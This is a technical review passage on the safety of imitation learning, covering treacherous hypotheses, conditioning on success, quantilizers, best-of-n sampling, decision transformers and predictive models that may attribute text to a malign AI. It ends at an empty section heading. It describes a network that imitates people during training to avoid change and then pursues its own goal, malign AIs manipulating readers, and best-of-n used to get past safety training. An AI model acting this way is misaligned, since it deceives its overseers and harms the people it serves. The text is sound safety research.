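Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced learner trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, even without queries. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who expects otherwise needs a rigorous argument.

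This reasoning alone supports only an additive guarantee, which allows a rare but disastrous difference from the demonstrator. Treacherous hypotheses are a proposed cause of this kind of difference. Cohen and Hutter therefore examine six published arguments that such a difference is likely, and reject each one.

In 2016 Christiano made an argument that he considers possibly rather than probably correct. A predictor considers many models of where its data came from. In some of these models, intelligent beings in another universe choose data to broadcast, in case a predictor in a world like ours is simulating them. They pick a world at random from those that are important and that they could exploit. If the broadcast matches the predictor's data, their model gains weight, and they can then insert a false prediction that serves their interests.

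Such a model could gain weight because a good explanation has to specify the place in the universe where the data come from as well as the laws of physics. That takes many bits, and beings who concentrate on important places might save some of them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to pick the same place, so their model needs those bits too. The predictor can also directly use whatever distribution over important worlds the beings use. The hypothesis "the data come from a random important and exploitable world" works as well as the one with the beings, without describing them or their broadcasts. If that description takes 50 bits, the direct hypothesis starts with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the weight. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that something like it explains our own observations.

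The comparison depends on how many bits it takes to state the distribution. If "important and exploitable" has a short definition, Cohen and Hutter are right. Christiano's earlier point about short programs that produce longer ones suggests how they could be wrong: describing a universe in which beings evolve and work out the distribution might take fewer bits than stating it directly. Cohen and Hutter assert without proof that the direct version is simpler, and they give reasons to doubt that the beings would bother with the scheme.

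Cohen and Hutter also answer the 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues, as others apply it to imitators. In that argument, a network contains a planner that imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal afterward. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in training would lead the planner to believe that its outputs affect a world that persists after the next update. They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. Another part of the network must already compute what a person would do, and during training the planner only approves the result, which a constant could do just as well. They compare it to a network that learns to recognize both images and music, and gradually loses its ability to recognize music once the training data contain only images.

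Cohen and Hutter say that this second objection is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They are more confident that imitation learners differ from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, whose training rewards competence rather than resemblance to people. They consider those agents a real extinction risk and advise regulators to restrict them without restricting imitation learners as heavily.

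## Selecting the demonstrator's best outcomes

An imitator that perfectly copies the agency's employee is as safe as she is, but it recommends restaurants only as well as she does. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider this the basic problem with imitation learning, since there is no reason to expect such a model to exceed the abilities of the people it copies.

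But the employee has good months and bad months. Someone who wants better than average results can sample many months from the imitator and keep only those in a *success event* G, such as the 10 percent with the highest profit. This is called *conditioning on success*, and it doesn't require knowing what made the good months good. The sampling should happen in simulation or on paper, because discarding a month that really took place would not undo the harm done in it.

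### The price of conditioning

Suppose the imitator satisfies a bounded-factor guarantee, M(B) ≤ c·D(B) for every event B. Among the runs that remain after selection, the share that are bad is

M(B | G) = M(B and G) / M(G) ≤ M(B) / M(G) ≤ c·D(B) / M(G).

Selection therefore weakens the constant from c to c/M(G). Once M(G) is as small as c·D(B), the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the probability of B. Selection also divides the ε in an additive guarantee by M(G). If ε is 1 percent and success occurs in one run in 100, that guarantee no longer limits the probability of any event.

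All of this holds even if the imitator is perfect, so that M equals D and c is 1. Suppose the employee falsifies the accounts in one month out of 10,000, always producing a record profit, and reaches a record honestly in one month out of a million. In 100 million months there are 10,000 fraudulent records and 100 honest ones, so if we condition on a record, the month is fraudulent about 99 percent of the time. If we instead keep the best 10 percent of months, 10,000 of the 10 million we keep are fraudulent, or 0.1 percent.

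| Share of months kept, M(G) | Factor 1/M(G) | Fraudulent share of the kept months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0101% (records only) | 9,901 | 99% |

The limit is exact in every row because fraud always puts a month among the best. In general, Bayes' rule gives

M(B | G) = M(B) · M(G | B) / M(G),

so the probability of a bad act rises only to the extent that the act makes success more likely than usual. Selection removes harms that get in the way of success and multiplies harms that help. In the example, honest records are rare because the employee lacks the skill, and fraudulent ones are rare because she has scruples. Conditioning on the result overrides both.

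The success event also includes outcomes that only look like success to whoever is measuring them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a model to be helpful. The result may correspond to the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fits the same rewards.

Luck causes a further problem. Suppose the employee bets the month's takings on a horse in one month in 100, the horse wins one time in 1,000, and only a winning bet brings a record. No record month ends in bankruptcy, so M(bankruptcy | G) is zero. But conditioning on record months makes the bet 100 times as likely, while the horse's chance of winning stays the same. An imitator that does in the real world what she did in her record months will therefore bet every month and lose 999 times in 1,000.

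### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a form of limited selection called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1 it only imitates, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches an optimizer that chooses the best of all the actions the person might take.

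A quantilizer conditions on the event G that an action is in the top fraction q, so M(G) = q and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any nonnegative cost, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Setting the cost to 1 for histories in B and 0 elsewhere recovers the limit on the probability of B.

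MIRI's example is an AI told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An optimizer would crash the market if that made the most money. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most 10 times as often as the traders it is based on, even if nobody had told it to avoid crashes.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this cost limit achieves a higher expected utility. The limit has to hold for every cost function, including one that is zero for all actions but one, so no action can have more than 1/q times its base probability. The best policy under that cap is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the total reaches one.

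One objection to agents that only need good results is that they could get them by building an optimizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if building one is a bizarre action under the base distribution. This protection depends on how rare the action is. If one action in 1,000 in the base distribution hands the task to an optimizer, and such actions always rank at the top, a 0.001-quantilizer will always hand the task to an optimizer.

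MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how this can ruin the guarantee. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. The demonstrator's average implicit reward is at least −k. If the implicit part can never be positive, a quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least −k/q. If it can be as high as c, the limit worsens to

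−k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the worst case is −10 when c is 0 and −28 when c is 2. The demonstrator's good actions can offset her bad ones in the average, and selection may keep only the bad ones. If the implicit part has no upper limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrator has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a hopping robot earned explicit reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalized. Agents that optimized the explicit reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had higher true scores than those agents.

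On the hopping task, the quantilizer that kept the top 1 percent of recordings clearly beat plain imitation, but those that kept larger fractions were little better than imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three tasks, the theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximate a quantilizer, because they learn from a sample of recordings and not from the base distribution.

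### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models use a simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*. They draw n answers from a model, score each with a reward function and return the highest-scoring one. This method can return a bad answer only if at least one of the n draws is bad, which is at most n times as likely as a single draw being bad. The same argument shows that best-of-n raises the probability of any event by at most a factor of n.

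In the fraud example, best-of-10 picks a fraudulent month about 0.1 percent of the time, best-of-100 about 1 percent, and best-of-10,000 about 63 percent. An attacker can also use selection, by drawing many answers from a model and picking the most harmful. Even a model that rarely gives a harmful answer will eventually give one if the attacker keeps drawing. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites two groups that found best-of-n effective at getting past a model's safety training.

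Beirami and colleagues also corrected a formula that many papers had used for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n. They prove that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers with equal probability, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better answer, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. But the formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely, as with long texts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

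Exact conditioning is simpler. It multiplies the probability of every history in G by 1/M(G), so every log ratio, and therefore the KL divergence, is ln(1/M(G)). In the fraud example, conditioning on a record profit gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, which is enough to raise the fraud rate from one in 10,000 to 99 percent.

The next table compares a quantilizer and best-of-n with the same cap on the ratio, for a model that gives each answer a very low probability. The *win rate* is the chance that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh draw from the original model. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. For a quantilizer, it is 1 − q/2.

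| Largest factor for any event | Quantilizer: KL (nats) | Quantilizer: win rate | Best-of-n: KL (nats) | Best-of-n: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 99.5% | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 99.95% | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The quantilizer wins more often than best-of-n for a given cap on the ratio, as Taylor's optimality result implies, but best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence. A quantilizer with a KL of 1.40 nats, the same as best-of-10, keeps the top 25 percent of answers and wins only 87.7 percent of the time. Beirami and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues proved best-of-n asymptotically optimal in its tradeoff between reward and KL, and that Mroueh extended the KL bound to models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

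KL is the wrong basis for choosing between a quantilizer and best-of-n when the harms are rare. The quantilizer that keeps the top 25 percent makes no event more than about 4 times as likely, while best-of-10 can make an event up to 10 times as likely. KL also understates how much protection best-of-n gives. If the demonstrator gives a harmful answer one time in a billion, best-of-100 gives one at most one time in 10 million. The general inequality for KL, applied to best-of-100's 3.62 nats, only bounds that probability at 21 percent.

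### Selecting again at every step

The methods so far each select once, from whole runs. If an agent instead picks the best of several options at every step, the factors from each selection multiply. If it keeps the top fraction q at each of T steps, a history can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. For example, keeping the better half of the options at each of the 2,048 requests from one client allows a factor of 2²⁰⁴⁸, which is more than 10⁶¹⁶.

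Suppose the employee answers 50 questions, independently choosing yes or no with equal probability, and an imitator always gives the answer that scores higher. The imitator is certain to produce one particular sequence, which she would produce with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though no single answer in it is unusual for her. If that sequence spelled out the passcode to the agency's bank account, the harm would come entirely from the combination of answers. MIRI reports that Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

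Harms that take only one step are much less of a problem. If the imitator's chance of harm at each step is at most p, whatever has happened before, selection raises it to at most p/q, and the total chance over a run of T steps is at most T·p/q. With p at one in a billion, q = 0.1 and T = 2,048, that is about 2 in 100,000. How much repeated selection increases the risk therefore depends on whether a harm can build up from many acceptable steps, and an observer can't rule that out without being able to list the possible harms.

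An imitator can also select repeatedly without anyone intending it. Suppose it conditions on a record profit for the month and updates as the month goes on. After a bad first half, a record profit is almost impossible to reach honestly, and nearly all the remaining paths to one involve fraud or a wild bet. The imitator then gives these acts a high probability, although the employee would have accepted a poor month. Each piece of bad luck can cause another round of selection, so the overall factor for a run in a world with chance events can exceed 1/M(G), even if the aim never changes.

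Selection in blocks lies between the two extremes. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best of n continuations after each block of text reaches similar tradeoffs between reward and KL with an n about 10 times smaller than choosing among complete texts. But the factors multiply across blocks, so best-of-10 over 20 blocks can raise the probability of some complete texts by a factor of up to 10²⁰, compared with 100 for a single best-of-100. Its KL divergence can be as high as 28 nats, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-billion event certain.

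### Chaining imitators instead

Another way to achieve more than one demonstrator can is to combine many imitators without selecting among their outputs, as in Paul Christiano's proposal HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"). A person answers a hard question by asking imitators of herself about parts of it, and each imitator can consult further imitators, until the parts are easy. The tree may contain a huge number of calls, but each imitator does only what she would do if given the same question.

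If the demonstrator causes a disaster in a given call with probability at most p, then N perfect imitators cause one with probability at most N·p. For a million calls, each with a risk of at most one in a billion, the total risk is at most 0.1 percent. A million real people doing the same work would carry the same risk. Harms that build up over many calls are also no more likely than they would be with those people, because nothing in the chain favors one answer over another.

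Imitation errors break this equality. Suppose each call raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 1 + ε. This barely affects the probability of a disaster within one call, but for a pattern across a whole tree of N calls, the factors can compound to (1 + ε)ᴺ. With 1,000 calls, an ε of 1 percent allows a factor of about 21,000, and an ε of 0.1 percent allows 2.7. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano therefore wrote that HCH may need ε as low as 1/N. He also thought the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 1/ε. A tree of N calls would then need on the order of N queries, though an unknown constant could make the number much smaller.

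For the pessimistic imitator, ε is the query probability θ, so if ε is 1/N, the imitator makes about one query on average over the whole tree. Cohen doubted that anything much above 1/N would be good enough. Christiano suggested that a predictor might do better if it updated on what the demonstrator would have done elsewhere in the tree, but neither worked this out.

The limit p must also hold for the questions that arise inside the tree, which may be unlike any the person has faced. A low error also solves only part of the problem, since Christiano himself said that HCH is probably not aligned even if the simulation is faithful. Builders of such a tree typically train each imitator on what a person does with help from the previous one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model then learns partly from its own outputs, which makes it more likely to predict what an AI would do instead of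 what a person would do. It may also start to predict itself, and several different answers can then each be self-confirming.

### How far mild selection can go

For a single selection with a moderate q, the factor is small and the benefit can be large. Suppose the quality of the demonstrator's runs follows a bell curve. The top 10 percent average 1.76 standard deviations better than her typical run, the top 1 percent 2.67 and the top 0.1 percent 3.37. Selecting from the top 10 percent therefore gives more than half the improvement of selecting from the top 0.1 percent. If she causes a disaster once in a billion runs, taking the best 10 percent raises this to at most once in 100 million. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a practical way to do this with *decision transformers*, models that predict the reward before producing the output. A user can ask for a chosen level of reward and so use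 the model as a quantilizer, although asking for a reward far above anything in the training data is dangerous.

This argument assumes that the score measures quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If very large gaps are fairly common, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. In the fraud example, the gap is enormous in one month in 10,000. A bell curve fitted to ordinary months would not reveal these months, but they already make up a tenth of the top 0.1 percent.

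The other weak point is the assumed disaster rate of one in a billion. Testers who watch 10,000 runs without seeing a disaster can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The resulting upper bound for best-of-100 is about 3 percent. The demonstrator's real rate may be far lower, but the people choosing n would need other evidence for that, such as knowledge of her character or physical abilities.

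Mild selection also gives only mild improvement. On the bell curve, a run six standard deviations above the demonstrator's average occurs about once in a billion, so conditioning on runs that good can make an action up to a billion times as likely, which uses up the whole margin in the example. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for written answers, where best-of-n, a close relative, is widely used. It is fair for tasks that people almost never accomplish, because they require a small q, and the guarantee then rules out almost nothing.

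## Conditioning on outcomes the demonstrator never reached

Selecting an imitator's best runs makes the demonstrator's rare shortcuts more frequent, even if the imitator is perfect. A real imitator also makes mistakes, and selection makes those more frequent too.

Suppose the agency's employee never falsifies the accounts and honestly reaches a record profit in one month out of a billion. Her imitator reaches honest records at the same rate, but in one month out of a million it falsifies the accounts, which also produces a record. A trillion simulated months then contain about 1,000 honest records and a million fraudulent ones. If we keep only the record months, the imitator falsified the accounts in about 99.9 percent of them.

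The total variation distance between M and D is one in a million, too small for ordinary testing to reveal. But if the errors that reach G have total probability e, and the imitator gets everything else right, those errors make up a fraction e/(e + D(G)) of the selected runs. The table shows this fraction for e = 10⁻⁶.

| Demonstrator's success rate, D(G) | Errors among the selected runs |
|---|---|
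| 10% | 0.001% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

A Bayesian imitator treats a request for success as evidence. Conditioning on success, G, multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigns to G. Suppose a false hypothesis has a millionth of the posterior weight but makes G certain, while the true one has nearly all the weight and gives G a probability of one in a billion. After conditioning, the false hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the true one.

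### When the demonstrator never succeeds

The last row of the table raises a different problem. Suppose no starred restaurant in the city serves dinner for under 30 euros, and the agency's manager wants dinners at that price for the client who always wants a star. The employee has said yes to a star 34 times in a row, so the hypothesis "2/3" has about a millionth of the weight of "1". Hypothesis "1" gives a dinner at that price probability zero. If the manager samples from the Bayesian imitator and keeps only the cheap dinners, they all come from hypotheses that the data had almost ruled out, so the client gets a restaurant without a star and quits.

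D does not determine what the employee would have done given a limit of 30 euros, because her conditional probability of an event A given G is D(A and G)/D(G), which is 0/0 here.

Taking a limit does not help. Let P be any policy that sometimes reaches G. Suppose a second demonstrator follows P for the whole run with probability δ and otherwise behaves exactly like the employee. All her successes come from P, so her behavior given G is the same as P's, however small δ is. P could be a concierge who knows excellent cheap restaurants, or a prankster who sends clients to a petrol station. If δ is 10⁻³⁰, no record of realistic length could distinguish either version of the second demonstrator from the employee, yet the two versions behave completely differently given G. An imitator conditioned on G will still produce something, but its output depends on the prior and on approximation errors,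 because the employee has no behavior given G for it to match.

### Conditioning the pessimistic imitator

The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues should do better than the Bayesian one. None of their five theorems covers conditioning, so the rest of this subsection is based on the imitator's definition.

As long as the top set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator cannot commit the one-in-a-million fraud, because the demonstrator never commits it. But under the definition, the imitator's probabilities can also fall far below hers.

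Suppose that each month the employee has a one in 100,000 chance of thinking of a brilliant deal that brings a record profit, and a one in 10 million chance of falsifying the accounts, which also brings a record. A rival hypothesis gives the fraud its true probability but gives the deal probability zero. A thousand ordinary months would hardly separate the two hypotheses, because those months are only 1 percent less likely under the truth than under the rival. Both are therefore in the top set, and the query probability θ is 10⁻⁵.

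| Way to a record | Demonstrator | Imitator without asking | Imitator including queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant deal | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fraud | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The imitator makes the deal only if it queries the demonstrator and she then happens to think of it, which has probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵. Among record months, 1 percent of the demonstrator's are fraudulent, compared with 99.9 percent of the imitator's. Yet the imitator was never more than 1.00001 times as likely as the demonstrator to take any action.

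In this example, the ratio of D(deal) to M(deal) is 100,000. If the demonstrator's probability for the deal were d, the ratio would be 1/d, so no constant bounds it. An upper bound on the imitator's probability of every event is therefore not enough to make conditioning safe. Safe conditioning also requires a lower bound on M(G), and pessimism lowers M(G).

Each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the deal, so the imitator needs about 100,000 queries per deal, which is as many months of work as the demonstrator would need on her own. If she could never think of the deal, no number of queries would produce it.

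When D(G) is zero, the imitator can reach G only in runs where the truth has dropped out of the top set. By Theorem 2, the probability of such a run is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion for the agency, but conditional on reaching G it is 100 percent. If D(G) is instead one in a billion, runs without the truth could still make up about 84 percent of those that reach G, assuming that all of them reach it and that the other runs do so at the demonstrator's rate.

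### Policies that take a target as input

Decision transformers are a practical form of conditioning in which a user asks for a chosen level of reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber and others proposed the idea in 2019, and the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues made it popular in 2021. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on recorded runs in which each action comes with its *return-to-go*, the total reward that the run went on to earn. The network learns to predict the next action from the recent returns-to-go, situations and actions. To use it, a person enters a target return, and the program lowers that target by each reward received.

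The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as closer to conditional behavior cloning than to ordinary reinforcement learning, because it never estimates an action's value. The transformer seems to matter less than the conditioning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a much smaller network and matched its results on most of the simulated walking tasks they tried.

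With unlimited data, Bayes' rule determines what such a policy does. It takes each action with the demonstrator's probability, multiplied by how much more likely than usual the target return is after that action. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when this gives good results. Their main theorem has three conditions:

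- *Coverage.* From every starting situation, the demonstrator earns exactly the target return with probability at least κ, which must be above zero.
- *Near-determinism.* At every step, the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε.
- *Consistency.* The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run has T steps, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

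ε·(1/κ + 2)·T².

With 100 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 4 if half of the demonstrator's runs earn the target. If 1 percent do, the limit is 102, which is more than any run can earn. When ε is zero, the policy reaches the target for any κ above zero. The theorem does not apply when κ is zero, which is the undefined case described earlier.

Training a network on limited data adds another term, which also grows as 1/κ. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the network falls short of the ideal conditioned policy by at most (C/κ)·T²·√(2L), where κ now has to hold in every situation. L is the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities given the return and the network's, and C is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy and the demonstrator visit a situation. Even with C = 1, T = 100 steps and κ = 1 percent, the bound guarantees a shortfall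 below 1 only if L is below about 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats. As in the record months, an imitation error matters more the rarer the success is.

Coverage can be tiny even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with four situations and two actions in each, where every moderate target makes the worse first action more likely. Only a very high target favors the better one, and collecting a run that good takes on the order of 10^(T/2) attempts, where T is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 10 billion attempts.

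They saw a similar failure in a simulation. The recorded runs were random walks by a point on a plane, and a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal in the middle. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so hardly any recorded run had a positive total. The return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive total. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, they did well, though not as well as the best method that estimates the value of actions.

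### Luck

The near-determinism condition excludes worlds in which success depends partly on chance. As with the horse bet, a policy can copy what the demonstrator did in lucky runs, but it cannot copy the luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with three actions that the demonstrator takes equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, and it never pays exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble that averages −2.5. A policy that asks for a return of 1 therefore earns

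2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, however much data it has. Taking the safe action every time would earn 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy reliably reaches a target only if the environment's responses have the same distribution in the runs that hit the target as in all runs. Winning a bet on a horse race fails this condition, because the chosen horse wins in every run that hits the target.

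Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the environment's next response. It then labels each run with the average return of its group and conditions on that average. In the gambling example, a group could contain all runs with the same action, so its average would include both losing and winning bets. A quantilizer avoids the same problem by ranking actions by expected utility.

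Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer on three tasks where the best possible average is 1. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and the Decision Transformer −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, they scored 0.81 and 0.57, and increasing the data from 250,000 steps to five million did not help the Decision Transformer. In Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's score there as 0.8 in its summary of results but at most 0.2 in its text, so the size of ESPER's lead is unclear. ESPER also depends on a good learned model of the environment, and its results can vary with the grouping.

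### Is success conditioning safe by construction?

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success, for any yes-or-no definition of success. In each situation, the policy's first-order relative improvement equals its *action-influence*, the variance of the success probability across the demonstrator's actions divided by the square of that probability's mean. This improvement also equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old, an average of squared changes that becomes very large when a rare action becomes common. Russo concludes that the method is conservative, because it never moves further from the demonstrator than it can improve.

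If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the demonstrator takes them equally often, conditioning on success raises her success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which closes only 1 percent of the gap to the better action. Russo describes this as the typical failure, in which the policy hardly changes and the lack of change is easy to see.

The identity also holds for the horse bet, but there the change is large, because the agency goes from betting in one month out of 100 to betting every month. The action-influence is 99, so the chance of a record rises by 99 times its original value, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, but the agency almost always goes bankrupt. Russo warns that conditioning on a return above some threshold can work against the real objective in this way.

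Russo's guarantee therefore covers only the success event, and the probability of any other event may rise. It also requires that the demonstrator have some chance of success from every situation and that the conditioning be exact. Neither requirement is met when an imperfect imitator is asked for something the demonstrator never achieved.

### Asking for more than the data contain

According to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, a classical return-conditioned policy can do no better than the best recorded run. To try to exceed that limit, their method sets its target at each step to the best return that any recorded run earned from the current situation onward. It can combine the good opening of one run with the good ending of another, and they prove that it does at least as well as the classical method.

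The data support every target in this method, but repeating any selection at every step can still lead to a whole run that the demonstrator would almost never produce. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the best recorded return from a situation may have come from a lucky gamble.

A small theoretical literature studies environments that are nearly deterministic. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the behavior of policies trained by these methods changes continuously as the environment becomes deterministic. This appears compatible with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples of large losses at low noise, since the target in those examples is reachable only through the noise.

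*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) removed the highest-scoring runs from the records of two simulated walking robots, then asked the Decision Transformer for a range of returns. It often missed targets in the regions with little data. In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), the training data left out the range of actions that contained the best one. The Decision Transformer struggled to go beyond the actions it had seen, while methods that adjust actions using an estimate of their value could choose actions missing from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that training does not constrain what the policy does when the target is far above any return in the data.

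A policy can drift away from its training data even when the requested return is not too high. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) used a separate network to predict what would happen next at each step of a maze task. The network's typical error rose above a preset threshold during the run and stayed there for long stretches, because the history that the policy had produced no longer resembled the recorded ones. An ordinary Decision Transformer has no built-in way to detect this drift. The pessimistic imitator's query probability can roughly detect it, provided that the imitator's hypotheses disagree about unfamiliar histories.

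### When the likeliest author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers the case where the imitator is a language model that predicts text from the whole internet. A prompt works as a condition, because the model has to infer what kind of world would contain that text and continue it accordingly. A user who wants excellent research could ask for a paper that solves a famous open problem.

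Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game was that two exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 a computer had almost certainly produced it. Similarly, the further a request goes beyond what people are likely to write, the more likely it is that an AI wrote the text. Some of the AIs that could write it might be malign, and the text might be an attempt to manipulate its readers.

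The arithmetic is the same as for the record months. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to there already being a malign AI that would produce the requested text. If people would produce the text with probability 1 percent, the malign AI is the author about 1 percent of the time. If people would produce it with probability one in a million, the malign AI is the author 99 percent of the time. But here the predictor has made no mistake, since a perfect predictor with these beliefs would give the same answer.

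The predictor does not need to have seen text by a malign AI or to be very intelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust this researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

They found a small sign of the effect in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which wrote an article on the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer." The evidence is weak because OpenAI had already trained the model further on human feedback, which may have inclined it to call itself an AI. When asked to name the author at the start of the article instead, the model gave a person's name.

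### Proposed limits

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. One is to add conditions under which advanced AI is improbable, such as a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips. But a malign AI that already exists could fake news of any such event, so no condition about the future can push the probability of a malign AI below the predictor's estimate that one exists now. That estimate is one in 10,000 in the example above. Each added condition also makes the whole request less likely, and a request much less likely than one in 10,000 will mostly return the malign AI's text.

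Training only on older data lowers the estimate, since an AI of this kind was less likely to exist then, but the model loses recent knowledge. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author, but the filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wants.

Splitting a hard problem into many modest requests keeps each one plausible. But a user cannot feed the answers back in as new prompts, because years of research appearing overnight are evidence of an AI. Making many requests also creates more chances of a bad answer.

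The simplest proposal from Hubinger and colleagues is to limit how improbable the conditions are. The user lists increasingly improbable conditions, measures how the quality of the answers changes, and stops when it no longer improves, because going further would add risk without benefit. Hubinger and colleagues hope careful conditioning can extend the safe range from what a typical person would write to what the best conceivable group of people could write. They think nothing beyond this is safe to obtain by conditioning alone.

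### Objections

Hubinger and colleagues raise several doubts about their own argument. The predictor might explain an improbable paper without any AI, for instance by inferring that the whole field is further ahead, which would limit how strange its predictions become. It might also treat the request as fiction, or as a prompt written to elicit an answer, in which case its output would be useless but probably harmless. They are also unsure whether a language model is this kind of predictor, especially after reinforcement learning.

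The argument also depends on how likely a malign AI is to produce the requested text. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it would know what users ask for and would arrange for the matching text to appear. If only one in 1,000 malign AIs would do so, the figure of one in 10,000 falls to one in 10 million, and a malign AI would have written the one-in-a-million text about 9 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

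Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators are probably safe because their output resembles what people do. This does not resolve the concern, because that resemblance is lost when a user asks for work that people almost never produce.

Staying above the floor is difficult in practice because it depends on the predictor's probabilities, not the user's. A user might think that a nuclear war is a fairly likely way to slow AI down, while the predictor, with a better model of international politics, assigns it an extremely low probability. The condition would then fall below the floor without the user knowing. For future events, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the predictor directly for its probabilities. They expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present.

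## Reinforcement learning held close to a learned imitator, 2024–2025

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and changing it to increase that reward. This selects for high-reward behavior throughout training, whereas a user who prompts a predictor for improbable text selects for that text once. Developers of language models have commonly started from an imitator, a model that predicts what people write, and penalized the policy for moving away from this *base policy*. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues argued that the penalty gives little protection if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

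### Reward minus a penalty

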